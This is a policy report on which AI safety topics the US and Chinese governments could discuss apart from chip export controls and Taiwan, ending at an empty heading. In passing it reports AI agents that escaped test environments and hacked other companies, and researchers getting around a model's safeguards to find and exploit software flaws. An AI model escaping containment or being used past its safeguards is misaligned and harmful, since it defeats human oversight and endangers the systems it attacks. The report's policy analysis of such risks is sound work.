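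Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on reasoning rather than experiments, and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. No rating is worse than moderate, so the safest and riskiest areas are not very far apart. The reasoning behind the ratings is more useful than the ranking, especially on evaluations. Researchers found some years ago that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers use tricks like this to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, and developers have since built the same instruction into some of their products. A tester who explains a new trick to a rival may therefore help the rival improve its models.

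Scott Singer, one of Bucknall's co-authors, nevertheless recommended in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the two governments start with how to test models for extreme risks. They could discuss how to organize red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness before release. But Singer would forbid each side to explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or to share specialist knowledge in fields like biology. These limits mostly remove the disagreement with the ratings, because they split "testing methods" into two agenda items. One is how to organize and report a test, and the other is the test questions, prompts and scores. Only the first passes the information question.

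*Topics for Track IIs*, written by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) for unofficial meetings, applies a similar rule to research on making models safe. It favors methods with low "capabilities externalities", meaning they do little to make a model more powerful as a side effect. One example is detecting when a system behaves in a potentially hazardous way. Training models on human ratings of their answers, which developers do partly for safety, does not qualify because it also makes the models more useful.

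In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent an unauthorized nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. These devices were an ideal item to discuss separately. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive weapons information. The devices did not make Soviet warheads more powerful, and the United States gained from their use even if Moscow offered nothing in return. An AI equivalent might be a reliable way to stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided that a developer could explain it without revealing how its models work.

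Beijing also worries about the balance of power. Yuyuan Tantian, the state television commentary account, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review. In July Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". A measure that slows both countries equally on paper can look unequal to the one that believes it is behind. Precautions that don't affect either country's pace of development are therefore safer to propose.

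### Acting alone, and who has to come

A government that would benefit from a precaution whatever its rival does doesn't need a concession before taking it. Such subjects suit a dialogue, and the other side has little to gain by refusing to discuss them until it wins concessions elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which governments pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The statement that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in 2024 is an example of coordination, while the joint testing of a model by American and British government institutes is an example of collaboration. The United States and China could coordinate on many more subjects than they could collaborate on.

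If each country would take a precaution anyway, discussing it may waste a scarce meeting. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, suggests that governments could ask companies and researchers which safety efforts will be less successful without the other country's government. Asking both this and whether each country would act in its own interest is a better way to choose topics than asking either question alone. The best topics are precautions that help a country by themselves and help it more when its rival takes them too. For example, American safeguards against biological misuse stop people from misusing American models, but a terrorist who fails with an American model can try a Chinese one.

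Who attends the talks can determine what a delegation is able to discuss. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has an institutional setup that combines model-testing ability, national security authority, an understanding of industrial policy, and diplomatic coordination. Each delegation therefore has to borrow people from several agencies, who bring their agencies' other business with them. The United States set up its model-testing institute in 2023 inside the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. An American testing expert could thus come from the same department as the officials whose rules the Chinese side most wants to change.

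The 2026 talks have had this difficulty from the start. After the May summit, Bessent listed the planned "AI protocols" among its three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The September discussion then took place inside the trade consultations. Military participation causes a different problem, because Beijing has suspended military talks over Taiwan before. Kimmel notes that much of the expertise is outside government, in AI companies, universities and think tanks. Officials could ask experts there for written advice beforehand, which would let them send a smaller delegation from fewer agencies.

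### Why some promises are hard to check

Governments that only exchange views have little to check, but once one promises to do something, its rival will want to know whether it has kept the promise. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why governments have managed to limit some weapons and not others. Almost all the technologies involved are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications, so dual use alone cannot explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties matter.

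One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether civilian and military versions are developed separately, how governments deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but many military drones look like civilian ones. The harder it is to tell military and civilian uses apart, the more access an inspector needs to detect cheating.

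The other property, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors at an isolated nuclear plant learn mostly about nuclear plants, but in a shipyard or a drone factory they may learn about many weapons and products that the agreement does not cover. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, governments need intrusive inspections to trust an agreement, but those inspections would reveal too much for them to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

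To test the theory, they classified 24 weapons technologies. A few changed category over time, which gave them 29 episodes. Five of these fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. By their own assessment, 23 of the 29 episodes support the theory strongly and one supports it moderately. The other five are neutral, either because limits were unattractive for other reasons or because victors imposed them after a war.

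The most persuasive evidence comes from missiles and space rockets, which became easier to distinguish while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating. In 1964 the two countries discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. American analysts could now tell them apart, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles.

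Space technology, by contrast, became harder to sort by purpose. The first satellites had few uses, and intelligence agencies could identify what they were for. During the 1970s, military and commercial uses multiplied, and spacecraft gained the ability to dock with satellites, which could be used to repair or sabotage them. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information an inspection would disclose could create "an unacceptable risk".

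Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Whatever separates a military AI system from a civilian one is likely to be hidden in its code, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. This forecast deserves less confidence than their historical findings. The 24 cases on which they tested their theory exclude technologies that only enable or improve weapons, yet their conclusion describes AI as an enabling technology. Vaynman and Volpe also did the classifying themselves. The forecast covers only limits on military AI, so it gives no reason to think that the two governments cannot compare testing methods or warn each other about terrorists.

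*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to a more specific proposal that the United States and China declare in advance any training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computing power. Frontier training needs thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so it is easier to observe than biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. But one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To confirm that a run stayed under the limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training itself. The monitor would also learn how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

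Better monitoring tools may not solve this. In Daley's account, they also let the monitoring country infer more from each piece of data, so the other country shares less. The resulting uncertainty gives domestic critics a reason to demand more access, which worsens the fear of spying. Talks on a nuclear test ban stalled over this kind of problem in 1963. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

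This is consistent with Bucknall and colleagues' rating of verification among the safer areas, because they were rating research on methods, which can be developed using only information that both sides already have. Applying a method to a working data center could require information that only one side has. Daley recommends joint technical testing before negotiating positions harden, and cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The two governments could therefore discuss how a country might prove a claim about computing power long before either was willing to make such a claim.

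Vaynman and Volpe suggest getting around the dead zone by limiting what governments do with a technology rather than whether they possess it. The nuclear statement of 2024 is a limit of this kind. But other countries discover a violation only after the damage, and some conduct is hard to judge even then. A useful promise about behavior therefore has to describe something an outsider can see. In 2015, Xi and Barack Obama each promised that their country would not support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages". Kimmel calls this agreement unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

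### What negotiators and safety experts expect

Policy and corporate documents give some idea of where the United States and China already agree on AI. In a 2025 paper on promising topics for dialogue, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 such documents from the two countries, looking for overlap in the risks each country recognizes and in its approach to governing them. They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concerns about algorithmic transparency and system reliability, the importance of involving many kinds of stakeholders, and the use of AI to improve safety.

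These subjects are fairly safe for a first meeting, but most concern the everyday quality of AI systems, and governments have more urgent reasons to talk. Similar wording can also mislead. When Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could have meant protecting users or, as Kimmel notes of such phrases, protecting China's technology and security from foreign threats. The comparison is more useful for finding subjects that neither side will refuse to discuss than for predicting what they could agree on.

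Kimmel took some topics from that paper, added others from news coverage of the planned dialogue, and asked two groups of experts to rate the resulting twelve. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people who work on AI safety in Track 2 meetings. Everyone rated each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that a dialogue between governments could lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways US–China talks fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

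Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it was possible. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue. One was nuclear risk, on which the two governments already had an agreement. The other was using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software, the freely available code that companies and governments in both countries rely on. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help with the software but warns that fixing it would require close cooperation. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent.

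When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- reducing the risk that current or near-future models help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attack;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals;
- renewed discussions on nuclear risk.

The first three overlap so much that they could almost be one item. Kimmel argues that in each case experts can discuss the threat in technical terms and that the two governments' interests generally align. Software repair is not in the leading group, although the former officials thought it feasible.

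The survey had only thirteen participants, so its results are weak evidence. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic 5 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by more than 0.4 points on a scale that spans only four, enough to move a topic past the midpoint. Kimmel found the participants through professional connections and, for the Track 2 group, referrals, so neither group is a random sample. No Chinese official took part, which is a serious gap in a survey about what China might agree to. The participants' experience probably influenced their answers too, since the officials had watched dialogues collapse, while people who volunteer for Track 2 meetings presumably believe that talking helps.

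The survey also does not show why a topic seemed unfeasible. An official who expected Beijing to demand chips could have given the same low score as one who expected a crisis over Taiwan. These problems would need different remedies, because a demand for chips affects what is on the agenda, while a crisis over Taiwan could prevent the meeting from taking place.

### Ten issues compared

The table applies the five questions to ten issues and then marks the two disputes separately. "Yes" always favors separate discussion. Under Taiwan, "yes" means the subject does not raise the island's status or defense and does not depend on the armed forces. Beijing could still suspend talks on such a subject, as it did with climate change in 2022. The marks are judgments based on the arguments above and general knowledge of the two governments. An official with access to classified information might change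 several of them.

*Ten AI issues and their separability (this report's synthesis)*

| Issue | Needs no sensitive data | Leaves the balance of power alone | Each side gains by acting alone | Needs no military or trade ministry | Checkable without intrusion | Separable from export controls | Separable from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
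| Other military uses of AI | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Repair of open-source software | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Testing methods | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Loss of control | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
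| Open-weight models | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Declarations of computing power | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Warnings of serious incidents | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Ranking the issues by their number of yeses would be a mistake. Whether chips will come up depends largely on information and balance, while the answer on Taiwan depends more on the need for military officers, so the last two columns diverge. Nuclear launch and open-weight models, for example, have opposite answers in both columns.

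A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch requires no data about chips and takes away no weapons, and it would be prudent for a country to adopt even if its rival did not. The two presidents made this promise even though nobody can check it from outside. Discussing what it means for early-warning systems would require military officers, and Taiwan is the most likely place for the two countries to come close to a nuclear crisis. The high rating from Kimmel's former officials therefore makes sense for renewing the statement, but regular expert meetings on the subject would be far more fragile.

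Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the numerical values that make the model work, so that anyone can download and run it. The American and Chinese governments can each test the other country's published models without asking, which makes these models unusually easy to discuss. The topic also has no particular connection to Taiwan. Acting on the discussion is harder. China promotes open models as part of its cooperation with developing countries, and American critics of Beijing include the spread of these models among their complaints. If only one country restricted publication, its companies would lose users to the other's. A Chinese delegation could also reasonably ask why it should give up an advantage while Washington keeps its chip controls.

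AI-enabled cyberattacks are a popular topic for talks, but a difficult one. Criminals threaten both the United States and China, and each would gain by defending itself. But the people who know most about attacks often work for military or intelligence agencies, and describing an attack can reveal how a government detected it. American officials have also accused Chinese state hackers of preparing to disrupt US infrastructure in a conflict, so discussing cyberattacks also raises the issue of Taiwan. Repairing open-source software avoids most of these problems, because the finished repairs are public and protect everyone. However, Washington restricts China's access to some AI models, and Beijing could ask for access to the models used to find software flaws.

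Discussing loss of control may have more support in China than American officials expect. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, collected encouraging statements, so its examples don't show how common this view is among officials. The subject is also less hypothetical than it was in Geneva. Kimmel mentions AI agents that escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. The two governments could compare general lessons from such cases without discussing chips, but they would have trouble keeping chips out of a discussion about slowing development.

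Declarations of computing power fail all five questions. They are about chips by definition, and they would show each government how far ahead or behind it is. Kimmel warns that Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain its rise. On Taiwan the answer is only "partly", because a serious system would need figures from the places that make and host the chips, and someone would have to decide in what capacity Taiwan supplied them. Declarations may still be worth pursuing in technical research, but they are a poor choice for a first official meeting.

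Biological and chemical misuse is the only issue in the table that can be discussed separately from both disputes, and the results of Kimmel's survey also favor it. Officials could build on existing work. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* describes an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019, and a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of the AI risks from non-state actors. The science ministries and public health agencies could supply much of the expertise.

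The item still needs limits. Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing models for biological or chemical dangers can transfer the knowledge governments want to keep from spreading. A first meeting could cover how developers screen dangerous requests, who in each government handles a suspected case, and how companies that make DNA to order check their customers. The delegations should leave out the test questions, the models' scores and any description of a pathogen that would help someone make it.

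## Export controls: exclude them, trade them or discuss them elsewhere

Even a meeting about biological misuse can turn into an argument about chips if the Chinese delegation wants one. To prepare for this, the United States and China can leave export controls off the safety agenda, trade relaxation of some US controls for Chinese commitments on safety, or discuss the controls elsewhere, with other officials and on another timetable. The first and third options are easy to combine, and most of the argument in Washington is about whether to rule out the second.

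### How another issue changes a bargain

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-publicized attempts at linkage looked like power plays, in which a country that was strong in one area tried to use that strength in another. But they also saw that linkage can serve both sides, because a government may accept a loss on one issue if it gains enough on another. In a 1983 article on "negotiation arithmetic", James Sebenius treated the list of issues as something negotiators can change during the talks. Adding or removing an issue can make a deal possible or destroy one.

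If each item has a value for each side, a package passes only when both sides' totals are positive. The numbers below are invented.

| | Value to the United States | Value to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing exchange alone | +3 | +1 | Passes |
| Testing exchange plus chip relief worth −6 and +5 | −3 | +6 | Fails |
| A harder safety item alone | +4 | −1 | Fails |
| The harder item plus chip relief worth −2 and +3 | +2 | +2 | Passes |

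In the first pair, both governments want the testing exchange but lose it because chips were added to the package. The United States loses 6 from the chip relief and China gains only 5, so the combined gain falls from 4 to 3. China could in theory save the package by adding a concession worth more than 3 to Washington, but removing the chips would be simpler. In the second pair, the United States loses 2 from the relief and China gains 3. Neither the safety item nor the relief would pass alone, but together they leave both sides better off.

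Export control relief can be a bad bargain for Washington even when it does the United States little harm. Suppose Washington added relief worth −2 to the United States and +3 to China to the testing exchange. Both countries would still gain from the package, at +1 and +4, but the United States would have given up 2 for something China was willing to do anyway. This gives Beijing a reason to look reluctant. China would lose only 1 in this example by refusing the testing exchange, so a refusal is worth trying if Chinese officials think Washington might offer relief in response. A government that does not intend to make such a concession should therefore say so before the meeting.

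The arithmetic leaves out factors that matter a great deal for chips. Nobody knows the real values, and the Commerce Department and the Treasury might estimate them differently. China could also stop a testing exchange next month, while the United States could not take back chips it had already delivered. Negotiating several issues together also takes more effort, a point that Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, trace to the early work on linkage. For an AI meeting, that effort would include bringing in the officials who write chip rules.

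### Evidence for linking and for separating

The most systematic evidence that linkage works comes from military alliances. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied alliance negotiations between European governments from 1860 to 1945, including some in which a government offered trade concessions to win a partner. Most treaty collections contain only successes, so they cannot show whether such an offer made an alliance more likely. Poast therefore searched diplomatic histories for failed talks. The full data set goes back to 1815 and has 308 negotiations, of which 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not.

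Poast then matched negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not. Between 1860 and 1945, an offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, according to Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. This estimate may be too high, because historians may have left trade offers out of their accounts of failed talks. Allowing for this, Poast calculated that the effect could be no larger than 23 points. The number of cases is also small, since only 20 of the 308 negotiations included any economic offer and only 12 of those offers were about trade.

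For the years before 1860 the result was the opposite. Trade offers lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though Poast urged great caution because there were so few cases. An added issue helps only if the other side wants what is offered, and European governments did not yet put much value on free trade agreements, so a benefit would have been surprising. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies but refused when Britain asked it to open those colonies to British trade.

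Chip relief also differs from these offers because the United States would be strengthening the country that the controls are supposed to hold back, whereas a government that gives trade concessions to a future ally strengthens its own side. Many American officials would therefore see chip relief as working against the purpose of the talks.

An experiment from the same literature supports separation, but it also supports exploring values before negotiating. Druckman, Broome and Korper (1988), in *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution*, had pairs negotiate over issues that involved both interests and values, under three conditions. In the "values-first" condition, the pairs first did exercises to understand each other's values. In the "interests-first" condition, they concentrated on their interests and left values out of the negotiation. In the third condition, their interests came directly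 from their values, but they had not explored those values beforehand. Pairs in the first two conditions reached more resolutions than those in the third and viewed the negotiating climate more favorably. The values-first pairs were also more cooperative in discussion than the interests-first pairs.

In the chip dispute, how many chips China can buy is a matter of interest, while China's right to develop and America's right to protect itself are closer to values. Geneva looks most like the experiment's third condition, because there is no public sign that officials had discussed the suspicion of containment behind China's complaints. If the experiment is a guide, leaving chips off the agenda works when that suspicion does not affect the remaining items. When it does, it is better to discuss the suspicion first.

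It is only a modest guide, because none of the participants had to answer to Congress or the Politburo. A 1991 follow-up, *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution: Familiarity or Liking?*, found that people were less willing to compromise with opponents they knew less well or liked less. The values-first exercises may therefore have helped because participants got acquainted, not because they understood each other's values. That would be good news for the AI talks, since officials can get to know each other more easily than they can agree about containment.

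### Chips for safety

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, is among the few American commentators openly willing to trade export controls. He thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory, a news site that surveyed the debate after the Beijing summit. Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks they should be open to compromise, pointing out that China built powerful AI despite them. He also thinks the United States would lose little by loosening them.

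Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, as well as a wider bargain to end the competition over AI. In his account, the Geneva talks went badly because the Chinese delegation wanted the controls lifted, while the Americans had come to discuss extreme risks. He thinks a narrower conversation has since become possible because China has begun to invest in safety for its own reasons. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. If that is typical, Washington can get at least some of what it wants without offering chips, and those items belong in the first row of the table.

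Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, would tighten the controls while the talks proceed. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on safety and argues that only a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" can change its calculations. He told Politico that a larger American lead would let Washington work out the regulations it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. He also wants to keep export controls out of the dialogue (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

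Others make related arguments for keeping the lead. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argued in a May policy memo that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly. Governments might also avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. Bessent has said that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as he believes the United States is.

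McGuire's position contains some tension. If the pressure is supposed to make Beijing cooperate on safety, Chinese officials will want to know whether it would ease once they did. If it would, Washington is still offering a trade, just outside the talks; if it would not, the pressure gives Beijing no particular reason to cooperate. McGuire's argument about the lead avoids this problem because it does not depend on Chinese goodwill. A country with a comfortable lead has room to be careful and can set an example. But on that argument, the controls serve to make American AI safer, and it is less clear how they help the dialogue.

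Paul Triolo, an industry analyst at the consulting firm DGA Group, raised a more practical objection to the Anthropic memo. He wrote that it did not explain how deeper talks on safety would survive the diplomatic effects of tighter controls. In his view, a strategy that publicly treats Chinese progress as the product of loopholes and illicit copying "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier." His warning concerns tone as well as policy, and Washington could change its tone without relaxing any controls.

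Much of this disagreement is about how advanced Chinese AI would be without the controls, which nobody can observe. Mallaby sees capable Chinese models and concludes that the controls achieved little. McGuire and Anthropic can reply that the same models would have been better still with more chips. Until someone can settle this, American negotiators will not agree among themselves on how much the United States would give up by easing the controls, so it would be risky to build a first meeting on that trade.

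### What chips are worth to Beijing

Chinese writers tend to see the controls and the safety talks as parts of one policy, as in Yuyuan Tantian's warning that the talks could become another means of containment. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. There is some logic to this, since Chinese officials cannot easily check whether an American promise about model safety is genuine, but they can count licenses and deliveries.

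Beijing has nevertheless been slow to buy the chips it is allowed. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. Reuters reported during the May summit that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. By late May, Nvidia had not delivered any. AsiaOne reported that Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders" in November.

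The two sides explain this differently. Bessent says the Chinese want to build their own chips. Fudan University blames the conditions, which require that the US government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing. The testing requirement has led to Chinese fears of tampering and hidden back doors. Fudan adds that Beijing is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. Both explanations could be correct, and both make the trade harder. Offering more H200 licenses would be close to repeating an offer that China has not taken up. Newer chips would interest Beijing more, but the H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese companies can license, and Washington would be giving up much more by raising that limit.

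### A separate place for the controls

The United States already bargains over export controls in its trade talks with China. At the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, the two leaders agreed to a truce under which each side suspended some of its export controls. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the United States lowered tariffs and, in return, China acted on ingredients for fentanyl, bought soybeans and paused its controls on rare earths, the minerals that chip and car factories need. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani that export controls have since replaced tariffs as the main source of tension.

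Rare earths are a much better trade for chips than safety commitments are, because each country is holding back a physical product that the other's factories need, and each can see whether shipments resume. If American officials ever want to relax a chip rule in return for something, China has the most to offer in the trade talks. Fudan University also expects the two sides to deal with chips through phased, technical consultations on specific issues, which sounds like a separate channel.

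MacCarthy and Schonander recommend roughly this division. They want the safety talks to remain a dialogue between technical experts, with any further discussion of export controls held separately. They also say the United States should not use the safety talks to limit Chinese models, which is the aim of the controls, and should not press China to give up open-source AI. A Jewish World Review column on the talks similarly argues for keeping them separate from the rest of the economic contest.

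A separate channel for export controls works only if the two sides can make progress there. If Chinese officials raise the controls in the trade talks and are always told that national security is not negotiable, they have little reason to save the subject for those talks. They would also notice if the same ministers handled both subjects in the same week, as happened in New York. The talks on renewing the truce will show whether there is still any room to negotiate the controls.

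### When China raises them anyway

Delegates can still raise a subject that has been left off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the discussion in Geneva "veered into political and trade concerns". A complaint about export controls does damage when it takes over the session, or when the Chinese side will not continue without an answer. It does much less harm if it is short and both governments expect it. Officials could agree beforehand that each delegation may state its position on the controls once, that the Americans will refer the issue to the trade talks, and that the technical discussion will then go ahead.

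This lets the Chinese delegation report at home that it defended the country's interests, and the Americans report that they conceded nothing. It also makes it fairly clear, before a second meeting, whether exclusion worked. Exclusion worked if the Chinese experts went on to discuss testing after the complaint. If they had prepared nothing beyond the complaint, the problem was the purpose of the talks, as Singer thinks it was in 2024, and a better-worded agenda would not have helped.

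### The June order

Exclusion became more complicated on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models. Its letter to Anthropic required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the order's terms and cites public reports that a warning from an American company led to it. The company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

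Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers the order new in two ways. It treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had dealt with a model's weights or source code. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to control remote use, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

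On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it told Anthropic that neither model still needed a license, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported the change. Two weeks later, however, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government was still restricting Mythos 5 to approved American users. Perhaps the license requirement had ended while a limited release continued by agreement.

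The order showed that export controls and AI safety are hard to treat as separate subjects. It was an export control, but its purpose was close to Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. If an agenda simply excluded "export controls", an official who read it literally could refuse to discuss what a government should do when somebody defeats a model's safeguards, which is one of the most useful questions the two countries could take up. The exclusion needs to be narrower, and could cover chips, chipmaking tools, rented computing power and decisions about who may use a particular model, while leaving the technical response to a failed safeguard on the agenda.

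In June, a report of a safety flaw led to an export order, which also gave Beijing a reason to be careful about what it discloses. A Chinese expert who described a similar flaw in a Chinese model might fear that the Commerce Department would use the information to justify its next restriction. The American side could reduce this fear by promising not to pass material from the safety talks to the officials who write the controls. That would be hard to guarantee while the government's model testers work in the same department as those officials.

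Chinese officials could also cite the order as evidence that Washington decides who may benefit from AI. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the American approach a "de-facto licensing regime" in which the authorities decide which models the public can use. The order is weak evidence of containment, since it shut out Canadians and Germans as well as Chinese users. But Beijing could still respond to the order by asking for access to the models. Triolo considers such access "politically radioactive" in Washington, so American officials should have an answer ready.

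### New curbs before a summit

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November was a harder test because it came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold, which applies to the combined total for linked data centers, is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 H200 chips, based on Nvidia's published figures.

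The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. The policy had already been tightening for months. On 31 May, about two weeks after the Beijing summit, the department confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licenses too, as described in CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November rule did loosen controls on model weights by removing a general category that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. After June, however, nobody can be sure that the department will not restrict another model by letter.

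The timing could have been deliberate. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before meetings with Xi. It also says that the department, under pressure at home, was trying to look firm after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. If Washington uses controls to gain an advantage before summits, it is linking the issues itself and can hardly object when Beijing does the same. If the department was instead responding to the smuggling reports, the American officials handling the AI talks may have had no say in the date, and so could not have promised Beijing a month without new restrictions.

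China's response was angry but fairly limited. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry, which had announced the September discussion of AI, threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for a return to "consultation and cooperation", in a statement quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue in these statements. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met. According to Bessent, they agreed that day that humans should stay involved in military decisions. He said afterwards that this understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

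The rule's title did not help to keep the subjects apart. It refers to remote access to American "super intelligence technology", so Washington used the same name for what it was denying to China and what it wanted to discuss with China. There is no public evidence that the rule delayed the exchange due in November, but it could have given Chinese officials a ready reason to postpone it.

American officials probably cannot promise that no new controls will appear before an AI meeting, and Beijing would not believe such a promise. The officials can tell their Chinese counterparts in advance that new controls may come but that the technical session will go ahead regardless, and ask for the same assurance about Chinese countermeasures. They can also avoid holding the session in the weeks of three deadlines, when it would probably open with a discussion of chips. The trade truce expires on 10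 January 2027, public comments on the November rule close on 19 January, and data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until about 17 February to get a license.

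## Keeping technical talks going through a crisis over Taiwan

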